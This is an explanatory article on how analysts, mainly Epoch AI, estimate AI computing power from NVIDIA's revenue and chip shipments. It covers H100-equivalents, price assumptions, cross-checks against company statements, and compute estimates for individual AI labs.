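# NVIDIA GPU shipments as evidence in forecasts of AI computing power

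## What the chip counts measure and who makes them

NVIDIA is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. It first sold them for video games, but neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, and NVIDIA's data center GPUs now supply most of the world's AI computing power. People who forecast AI progress therefore treat the number of GPUs NVIDIA ships as evidence of how much computing power ("compute") AI developers have now and will have in a few years. NVIDIA publishes its revenue every quarter but a count of chips only occasionally, so analysts estimate the number of chips from revenue, then estimate compute from the number of chips.

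Developers use compute for research experiments, training (the long calculation in which a model learns from data) and inference (running a finished model for its users). Compute also accounts for most of their spending. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a nonprofit research institute, puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it has a breakdown.

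Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, know how much compute they have and how much each model took to train, but they seldom publish either figure. Epoch AI notes in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so it often has to infer their compute from electrical power or spending. Training figures for individual models have also become scarce. In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI could list was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). xAI had released that model more than a year earlier. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies could publish their models' training compute right away, since they already know it.

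Counting the machines one by one does not work well either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assembled a dataset of large AI computing clusters and estimated that the dataset captured only 10–20% of existing capacity. The researchers could estimate that share only by comparing the dataset with estimates of chip production and sales.

NVIDIA's accounts are more complete because they include sales to buyers who never mention their purchases in public. The company is the largest seller of AI chips, and every quarter it reports its compute revenue, which is the part of its data center revenue that comes from GPUs and servers rather than networking equipment. Epoch AI's NVIDIA model divides that revenue by an average selling price to estimate the number of chips.

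### The H100-equivalent

A count of chips is a poor measure of compute, because the chips differ so much and keep changing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs), shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, because the newer ones were more powerful. The word "GPU" is also ambiguous. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once spoke of six million Blackwell-generation GPUs when the company had shipped three million packages. Each package holds two pieces of silicon, and Epoch AI explains that Huang was counting the pieces.

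Forecasters get round this by converting everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the NVIDIA H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion is one multiplication:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

In Epoch AI's example, Google's recent TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, and a chip works faster when each number takes up fewer binary digits. Epoch AI chose 8-bit because it believes the major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training as well as inference. Other analysts have also adopted the unit, for example in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

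The formula uses a chip's specified peak speed, which the chip reaches only if data arrive fast enough from its memory and from neighbouring chips, and if the software keeps it busy. H100e also does not account for differences in memory. NVIDIA's H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same peak speed as the H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory against 80. The extra memory can matter a good deal for inference with a large model, which is why Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw speed. Epoch AI itself calls H100e "an imperfect proxy", though it also considers operations per second the single most useful metric. That seems fair, since this kind of error distorts comparisons between makers more than it distorts total growth.

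Epoch AI has changed how it calculates H100-equivalents (H100e), so its older and newer figures are not always comparable. Its 2024 estimates of how many chips Google and other large technology companies owned used 16-bit performance, while its 2026 data use 8-bit performance. For many chips the change makes no difference, because halving the precision roughly doubles the speed of both the chip and the H100. But some chips have no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI now compares their 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip of this sort that matches an H100 at 16 bits counted as 1 H100e under the old measure and counts as about 0.5 under the new one.

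The older estimate was also cruder in other ways. It covered only NVIDIA chips and TPUs, and it treated every NVIDIA chip sold from 2023 onwards as an H100. It converted the electrical power of Google's fleet into the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s by assuming that the whole fleet was as efficient as one TPU model. Anyone who draws a trend line from the 2024 totals to the 2026 totals will mistake some of these changes in method for growth.

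### The world total and NVIDIA's share

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power of all AI chips sold so far at more than 15 million H100e. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. The gap may partly reflect different end dates, since the later article gives a total of about 16 million H100e by the end of the third quarter of 2025, and the NVIDIA revenue data in Epoch AI's published method stop in October 2025.

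Epoch AI's overview, updated on 18 November 2026, also gives a figure of 20 million for late 2025, but this figure counts chips rather than H100e. NVIDIA made about half of the chips and accounted for over 66% of the computing power. The two totals can coincide because NVIDIA's ten million chips would provide about 13 million H100e, or 1.3 each, while its competitors' ten million would provide a little under 7 million, or 0.7 each. For forecasts of AI progress, NVIDIA's share of computing power is more relevant than its share of chips.

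These totals describe the market as it was a year ago. About 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held, the total reached nearly 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, but TPU shipments also suggest rapid growth. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, half of what the whole industry had sold in the last quarter of 2025. With a competitor growing this fast, it would be rash to assume that NVIDIA still has the share it had at the end of 2025.

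Epoch AI's chip sales figures are all estimates. Most of their 90% intervals (the ranges Epoch AI thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true value) run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for NVIDIA and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. It leaves out the smaller chipmakers.

### Sold, operating, owned and used

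Much confusion about AI compute comes from comparing numbers that measure different things. The figure of 20 million H100e covers chips that have been sold. NVIDIA records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, and Epoch AI points out that this customer may be a server assembler, so the final owner may not have the chips yet. The total excludes chips that NVIDIA has made but not sold. It includes old chips that their owners have switched off, although this matters little while most of the world's chips are only a year or two old.

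Fewer chips are operating than have been delivered, because a delivered chip still needs a building, power and installation. Nobody has a direct count, so Epoch AI estimates the number running from the total sold by some months earlier. This gives about 16 million H100e at the end of 2025 if the deployment lag (the time between a chip's sale and its first use) is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

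Data on who owns AI chips don't show who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly everything they use. Ownership data count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so they show almost none for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips.

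Google had acquired roughly 5 million H100e by the end of 2025, counting chips sold. Epoch AI estimates that around 4 million of these were in operation, allowing for a one-quarter lag. Google rents much of that capacity to outside customers and uses another part for search, advertising and video recommendations. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's frontier lab, used about 1.6 million, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Treating all of Google's purchases as DeepMind's compute would overstate the lab's compute about threefold.

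OpenAI's share of compute also depends on the choice of denominator. Its 1.7 million H100e are just under 9% of all compute sold by the end of 2025, about 11% of the compute in operation if the lag was one quarter, and over 14% if it was two. The comparison with operating chips is the right one because OpenAI's figure comes from data centers that were already running, but it relies on a guess about the lag.

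Many forecasters would most like to know a fifth quantity, the compute used in a single training run. H100e measure a rate, operations per second, while training compute is a total number of operations. Converting one to the other requires the number of chips in the run, how long it lasted and the fraction of peak speed the chips reached, and sales figures don't include the last two. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A cluster of 200,000 H100s, the size of xAI's Colossus in 2024, would therefore need 29 days at peak speed to match the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4, or 73 days at 40% of that speed.

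Sales figures also don't measure how a lab divides its chips between uses, and a lab could double its number of chips without making its largest training run any larger. According to Epoch AI's interpretation of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of its models.

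### The estimators

Epoch AI, whose figures dominate the public discussion, was founded in 2021. It provides its data for free and publishes the code of its NVIDIA model, so anyone who disagrees with an assumed price can change it and recalculate the count. Its stated purpose is to understand AI progress and its effects on society, and it warns readers not to use the data for financial analysis. It also has some commercial interest in the field, since it sells custom research and advice and advertises that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust its work.

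SemiAnalysis is a commercial research firm that covers the chip industry. It publishes long articles for general readers, but paying clients get its full models of chip production and data centers, and they get its news first. In its account of Google's TPU business, SemiAnalysis says it told clients in early September that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs, a month before Google and Anthropic confirmed it. The firm has good reason to be early and accurate, because it would otherwise lose clients. Outsiders see only the results it chooses to release and cannot rerun the model that produced them.

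Analysts at banks such as HSBC also estimate chip prices and volumes, which they use to forecast NVIDIA's revenue for investors. NVIDIA occasionally gives its own counts. Only NVIDIA knows the actual number, but it also has an interest in impressing customers and shareholders.

These sources are not fully independent of one another. Epoch AI relies heavily on the analysts' publicly available research, and says its own work is no substitute for the research that isn't public. Its chip prices draw on SemiAnalysis, HSBC and press reports, so agreement between its totals and those from SemiAnalysis is weaker confirmation than if the two were independent. The analysts' estimates can also differ widely. For one standard rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, Epoch AI found an HSBC estimate of $2.6 million and a SemiAnalysis estimate of $3.2 to $3.5 million. At a given revenue, a higher price per chip means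 fewer chips.

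## Estimating chips sold from NVIDIA's revenue

Epoch AI divides NVIDIA's revenue by price for each type of chip in each quarter since 2022. It leaves out earlier sales because a chip lasts perhaps three to six years, and sales have grown so fast that older sales hardly affect the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating which chips brought in the revenue and what buyers paid for them.

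### Compute revenue

| Period | Data center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2024 (to January 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 (to January 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| First three quarters of fiscal 2026 (to October 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

NVIDIA's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2025 is close to calendar 2024. Epoch AI interpolates to get counts for calendar quarters. Compute revenue includes some income from software and from renting out computing time. In 2024 this was about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion, so Epoch AI treats 95% to 99% of compute revenue as coming from hardware.

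For the quarter to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported total revenue of $115.8 billion and data center revenue of $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Data center revenue includes networking, but the model uses only compute revenue. In the same quarter of 2025, compute made up $43.0 billion of the $51.2 billion in data center revenue, or 84%, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. That share fell to 80% by the quarter to April 2026, when compute brought in $60.4 billion and networking $14.8 billion, according to the Indian broadcaster Public TV.

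NVIDIA gave those April figures under its old classification, as it was moving to one that divides data center revenue by type of customer. The new categories are "Hyperscale" (public clouds and large internet companies) and "ACIE" (AI clouds, industry and other enterprises). This split doesn't separate out compute revenue, so anyone who has only the split must assume a compute share. Compute revenue in the latest quarter was about $86 billion if the share was 80% and about $90 billion if it was 84%, roughly double the year-earlier figure in either case.

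NVIDIA has not yet filed its Form 10-Q, which contains its full accounts for that quarter. On 4 December 2026 it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had found weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that the company plans to file within a five-day extension. Such weaknesses mean that the company's procedures might fail to catch an error, not that it has found one. NVIDIA said they had not caused any misstatement of its past financial statements, but Gerut (2026) reports in *Nvidia is probing ex-sales chief for relationship with Super Micro exec* that it is re-evaluating certain shipments in Taiwan and how it accounted for them, so some revenue figures could still change.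 The effect on chip counts would probably be small compared with the uncertainty in chip prices. Epoch AI's price range for the main Blackwell chip extends about 12% either side of its centre, and an accounting error would have to exceed $10 billion in the latest quarter to matter as much.

### Which chips, and at what price

NVIDIA doesn't consistently publish sales by chip, but its executives discuss the mix when they present quarterly results. Epoch AI infers from their remarks that the H100 and H200 brought in about 80% of compute revenue in 2023 and 2024. Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data center revenue, and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. The chips NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export rules made up around 15% of sales while it could legally export them. To simplify its estimates, Epoch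 AI counts the H200 with the H100 and the B100 with the B200, and sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center GPU, to zero.

The mix of chip generations affects computing power more than the number of chips. At Epoch AI's central price for 2025, $1 billion buys about 39,000 Hopper chips, equal to 39,000 H100e. The same amount buys about 27,000 B200s, but these equal roughly 67,000 H100e because, by NVIDIA's specifications, a B200 in a rack system has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100. If a modeller assigns revenue to the wrong generation, the error in computing power can be large even when the total number of chips looks right.

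Prices are harder to find than the mix. The price used in the model is NVIDIA's compute revenue per chip shipped, which lies between the price of a bare chip and the price of a complete server. One breakdown of an eight-GPU H100 server put its price 38% above that of the eight GPUs. NVIDIA doesn't collect most of that premium, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers. A 2023 article estimated that complete servers brought in about 20% of NVIDIA's data center revenue, which would put non-GPU components at less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI widens its price ranges rather than modeling the server market in detail.

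| Chip | Assumed price per chip | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | Reports of about $10,000, plus an allowance for servers |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | Analyst and press reports during a shortage |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | Reports of $20,000–25,000, adjusted upwards |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | Server prices and Huang's sales figures |
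| H20 (for China), 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | Reports of $12,000–15,000 |
| B200 in a GB200 system | $33,000–42,000 | Rack prices, less networking and other parts |
| B300 in a GB300 system | $38,000–49,000 | The B200 price plus 10–20% |

For Blackwell, Epoch AI starts from the price of the NVL72, the standard rack of 72 GPUs. HSBC's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of that price come to about $36,000 and $44,000–49,000 per GPU, respectively. Part of the rack price pays for networking equipment, which NVIDIA reports separately, and part may go to other companies that assemble the racks. Epoch AI estimates $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU, then widens the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

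Epoch AI also estimated the price from the cost of production. If a chip costs *c* to make and the seller's gross margin is *m*, the price is *c* ÷ (1 − *m*). Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so a margin of 75% to 80% implies a price of $25,600 to $32,000 for the chip alone. It gives this estimate less weight because NVIDIA doesn't publish its margin on the B200, but the result is well below the price in the model, and Huang's sales figures also suggest a lower price.

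Each price is estimated as a range, so each count is a range too. If NVIDIA earned $10 billion from Hopper chips in some part of 2025, it sold between 333,000 and 455,000 of them. Where several inputs are uncertain, as with AMD's chips, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input from its range and calculates the count. The spread of the results gives the 90% interval. Adding more quarters doesn't remove an error in price, because the same wrong price is used in every quarter's count.

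The prices also need constant updating. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, brought in about $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026. That was nearly a fifth of data center revenue, and Epoch AI's published price ranges don't cover Rubin. Shilov also reports that rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028.

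### Comparing the model with Huang's figures

In late 2025 Jensen Huang gave outsiders a rare chance to test the model. He said that NVIDIA had sold four million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, excluding China, which works out at $25,000 each. Epoch AI's own estimate of Hopper revenue, which multiplies compute revenue by Hopper's share of it, comes to about $126 billion. The number of chips then depends on the price:

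$126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million chips

$126 billion ÷ $25,000 = 5.0 million chips

Epoch AI considers the higher price more likely, because Huang is unlikely to have rounded five million down to four. This leaves $26 billion of revenue unexplained. Huang may have rounded the $100 billion, and some of the revenue may have come from servers, software or L40s. The L40 can't account for much of it, because one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. Epoch AI may also have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to the A100 or Blackwell.

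Huang's figure of six million for Blackwell is a number of dies, the pieces of silicon inside each package, and every package has two. The specified speed of a Blackwell GPU is for the whole package, so mistaking the six million for packages would overstate the computing power sold by 7.5 million H100e. That is nearly half of the roughly 16 million H100e that all makers together had sold by then.

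With the dies converted to packages, the comparison through October 2025, excluding China, looks like this:

| | Huang | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +0.3 million |
| Blackwell chips | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −0.46 million |
| All chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −0.16 million |
| H100e, at 2.5 per Blackwell | 11.5 million | 10.65 million | −0.85 million |

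The model's total number of chips is only 2% below Huang's, but its total computing power is 7% below. The Blackwell shortfall amounts to about 1.15 million H100e, and the extra Hoppers offset only 0.3 million of that. Rounding doesn't explain the Blackwell shortfall, since the model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies and Huang said six million.

Epoch AI took Huang's figures into account when it set its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, so the model was partly fitted to the Hopper number it was compared with. This makes the close match weaker evidence that the model is accurate. The Blackwell comparison, where the model missed by 15%, is the better test.

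A lower assumed price for Blackwell chips would close the gap. Multiplying the model's Blackwell counts by the middle of their price ranges gives revenue of about $100 billion, or $39,000 per chip. Three million chips would bring in the same amount at about $33,000 each, the bottom of the range for the B200. Assigning less revenue to Hopper would close only part of the gap, because the 300,000 surplus Hopper chips represent around $8 billion, the revenue from only 200,000 more Blackwells. Epoch AI also suggests that NVIDIA may have sold more of the cheaper versions, such as the B100. Because the B100 is slower, the missing chips would then amount to somewhat less than 1.15 million H100e. Epoch AI left the difference unresolved, which seems reasonable for an error of this size, but its Blackwell counts are more likely too low than too high.

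### Counting from the factory side

Chip output can also be estimated without any prices, from the capacity of the factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the processors for NVIDIA and most of its competitors, makes them on silicon wafers. It then mounts the finished dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), using a packaging process called CoWoS. A chip needs all three inputs, so the scarcest one limits output:

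chips ≤ the smallest of
- good processor dies ÷ dies per chip
- CoWoS wafers × good packages per wafer
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

An analyst can estimate chip production from TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, the share each customer has reserved and the number of packages that fit on a wafer. This method works for companies that publish no chip revenue, and it gives an early signal because packaging comes before delivery. But TSMC's customers seldom disclose their reservations, the share of packages that work is uncertain, and finished chips can wait months before they reach buyers in servers.

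SemiAnalysis tracks production as well as prices. It has published a chart comparing how many packages of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, were made each quarter, but the chart doesn't give absolute numbers. Epoch AI used it to distribute its Trainium total over time.

Epoch AI takes many other inputs from SemiAnalysis, including an average selling price of $24,000 for both the H100 and the H200 in 2024, the NVL72 price, and a cost to Amazon of about $4,000 per Trainium2. It depends on SemiAnalysis most for Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the leading Chinese design. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make 653,000 of its 910C chips in 2025, while the investment research firm Bernstein expected 350,000. In *Data on AI Chip Sales*, an earlier version of Epoch AI's documentation, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) chose about 600,000 because they trusted SemiAnalysis's more detailed work. Agreement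 between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis therefore does not confirm the Huawei estimate. Their NVIDIA estimates share some price evidence, but the revenue comes from NVIDIA's own accounts.

### TPUs, Trainium and the chips without sales figures

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so Broadcom's revenue can be used to estimate how many it bought. Broadcom had $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and its executives indicated that about 65% of this, or $13 billion, came from custom processors and the rest from networking. Epoch AI assigns about $12 billion of the $13 billion to Google. It then estimates the price of a TPU from production costs. A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make, and at a margin of about 60% Broadcom would charge Google around $12,000. Epoch AI divides Google's spending by the average price of the TPUs in production to get the number of chips. The prices are less certain than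 NVIDIA's. One semiconductor research firm put the TPUv7 at $8,000, and at that price the same spending would buy 50% more of them.

Unlike NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips have no seller reporting revenue from them, because Amazon designs them itself and installs them in its own data centers. You et al. instead estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from those data centers. Using satellite data and statements from Amazon, they estimated that two sites Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million chips. They judged that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

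On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and Epoch AI allows for an error of perhaps 10% for this ambiguity. Even so, Epoch AI's first estimate was about 1.8 times too high, and the true figure was well outside its range.

Epoch AI's later figures show two mistakes in the first estimate. Epoch AI now thinks the two sites held about a million chips at the end of 2025. The first estimate relied on Amazon's target of a million chips for the Indiana site as good evidence that they were there, but Epoch AI now puts the number running there at about 714,000. This made the estimate too high by a factor of roughly 1.25. The larger mistake was guessing that the two sites held half of all Trainium2 chips, when they held nearly three quarters, which added a factor of about 1.4. Satellite images can help to estimate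 how much computing a building contains, but they can't account for chips in buildings that nobody has looked at.

A factory-side estimate would have been more accurate. Early in 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's CoWoS allocations to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. knew of this forecast but thought it looked too low given the data centers. Epoch AI now puts 2025 deliveries at about 1.1 million. One success doesn't show that the factory method is reliable in general. Estimates of Huawei's total output of Ascend chips in 2025 ranged from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis), though the low figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

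Estimates for chips without good revenue data could therefore realistically be off by a factor of two, and a forecaster should use wider ranges than the evidence seems to justify. Epoch AI has become more cautious, and in February 2026 it left the newer Trainium3 out of its model, accepting that its total for Amazon might be too low. These errors have little effect on the world total because NVIDIA supplies most of the computing power. The Trainium2 mistake came to about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the total sold by the end of 2025. Such errors matter far more for estimates of a single company's compute, above all for Anthropic, the main user of Trainium2.

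## Estimating how much computing power each AI lab has

To estimate one lab's compute from NVIDIA's total sales, Epoch AI first estimates who bought the chips, then who uses them. The evidence is much better for buyers than for users.

### Who owns the chips

For most of 2025, NVIDIA said when reporting results that large cloud providers brought in about half of its data center revenue. For the quarter to January 2026, it said its five largest hyperscaler customers brought in slightly over half. NVIDIA doesn't give each company's share, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of NVIDIA's total revenue, or about 21% of data center revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 NVIDIA AI chips in 2024, about twice as many as Meta.

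Epoch AI then checks these shares against the buyers' capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of NVIDIA's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, NVIDIA's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, which is hard to believe when Meta was expanding its AI data centers so fast. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%. The check works less well for Google and Amazon because both also spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon on warehouses too.

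Hyperscalers also get more chips per dollar, because they pay perhaps 5–10% less than smaller customers. If their share of the market is *h* and their discount is *d*, they get (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. With *h* at 50%, that is 3% to 6% more.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, Microsoft about 17%, Amazon 12%, Meta 11% and Oracle 5%. It estimates that the five companies' combined share was 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. They own only about 60% of the compute from NVIDIA chips, but their overall share is higher because Google and Amazon also own nearly all the TPUs and Trainium chips.

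Ownership data are of little use for estimating how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic have, because both companies rent it. Oracle's data center in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e installed by September 2025, around half of what Epoch AI estimates Oracle bought in the first three quarters of that year. OpenAI uses the site, but the ownership data list all of it under Oracle. NVIDIA said in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by renting from its customers. That company is almost certainly OpenAI, but NVIDIA gave no figure.

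Ownership data may soon become more useful for estimating Anthropic's compute, because the company has ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, those chips would provide more compute than Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

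### OpenAI's compute from its electrical power

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its capacity over several years. It gave the figures in gigawatts: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert them. A Hopper chip with its share of the server and other computing equipment draws about 1,453 watts and provides 1 H100e. A Blackwell draws about 2,090 watts and provides 2.53. For a fleet with 1.48 Hoppers to each Blackwell, the calculation is:

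(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 W + 2,090 W) ≈ 945 H100e per MW

1,900 MW × 945 H100e per MW ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The wattage figure is fairly reliable. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, disclosed its number of chips and its power capacity, which work out to 1,472 watts per Hopper GPU.

The ratio of Hoppers to Blackwells is less certain, because OpenAI hasn't published it. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that NVIDIA had sold a few months earlier, excluding the versions for China. The power method therefore depends on the sales model from the previous section. 1.9 GW would support 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were Hoppers, and 2.3 million if they were all Blackwells.

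Plausible errors in the mix are much smaller than that. Huang's figures suggested that Epoch AI had counted too few Blackwells and too many Hoppers, but correcting both counts would raise the estimate for OpenAI by only about 3%. The deployment lag matters more, because a longer lag means more of the chips OpenAI installed in 2025 were Hoppers.

Epoch AI's full model estimates OpenAI's computing power at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The model accounts for rounding in OpenAI's figures and for a 10% chance that they describe the power of whole buildings, including cooling, rather than IT power alone. Epoch AI thinks the whole-building reading is unlikely, partly because OpenAI would then have only slightly more than a million H100e.

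### Checking the estimate against cloud spending

Rental bills offer another route to the same number:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price of one H100e for an hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because its spending rose throughout both years, Epoch AI has to estimate the year-end spending rates from the yearly totals, then assume a price for compute.

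| | Power method | Spending method |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The estimates for 2025 are within 6% of each other. This is better confirmation than agreement between two chip counts would be, because the spending method uses neither OpenAI's power figures nor NVIDIA's sales. But for 2024, the spending method gives a figure about a third higher than the power method does. The intervals overlap, but the difference greatly changes the estimated growth in OpenAI's compute in 2025, which is 4.5-fold by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI published its capacity at the end of each year, so no one has to guess how spending rose within the year. That is a good reason, but extrapolations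 from OpenAI's growth in 2025 still depend on an uncertain starting point.

Both methods probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the estimates by up to about 25%.

### The five largest labs

In September 2026 Epoch AI published these estimates of the compute that five labs were using at the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
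|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power figure from OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its two large data centers |

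SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired. Its interval is the narrowest because most of its chips are in two data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has disclosed a good deal about them. Epoch AI's documentation lists an estimate of 635,000 H100e. The upper end of the interval is 787,000 because part of a second batch of chips at Colossus 2 may already have been running.

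For Google DeepMind, chip sales give a good estimate of what the parent company owns but not of what the lab receives. Epoch AI starts from about 5 million H100e and estimates that 69% were running, or 3.4 million. This is less than the 4 million it gave in May, because the newer model allows for longer deployment lags. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half:

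3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 57% figure is uncertain and could be as low as 40% or as high as 80%. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training uses about 40% of Google's compute. If that is right, and DeepMind's consumer products also need a lot of compute, DeepMind's share of Google's compute would be above Epoch AI's central estimate of 46%.

Meta, which owned about 2.3 million H100e, has the same problem because it also runs large AI models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier lab gets about half of Meta's operating compute, with a range from 33% to 80%. Part of the evidence is an offhand remark by analysts on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls the estimate "vibe-sy". A better count of NVIDIA's sales would do little to narrow either interval.

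The estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI, as a competitor, had an interest in making its own lead look large. Epoch AI widens this figure to a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less compute per watt than the NVIDIA chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rents.

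The memo's estimate that Anthropic had 74% of OpenAI's computing power is probably more accurate than an estimate based on spending. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill. If its computing power had been in the same proportion, it would have had only about 730,000 H100e. But two Amazon data centers, in Indiana and Mississippi, held around 670,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic probably used nearly all of them. That would leave almost nothing for the NVIDIA chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere. Anthropic may have spent less relative to its computing power because its chips were cheaper or because much of its capacity arrived late in the year.

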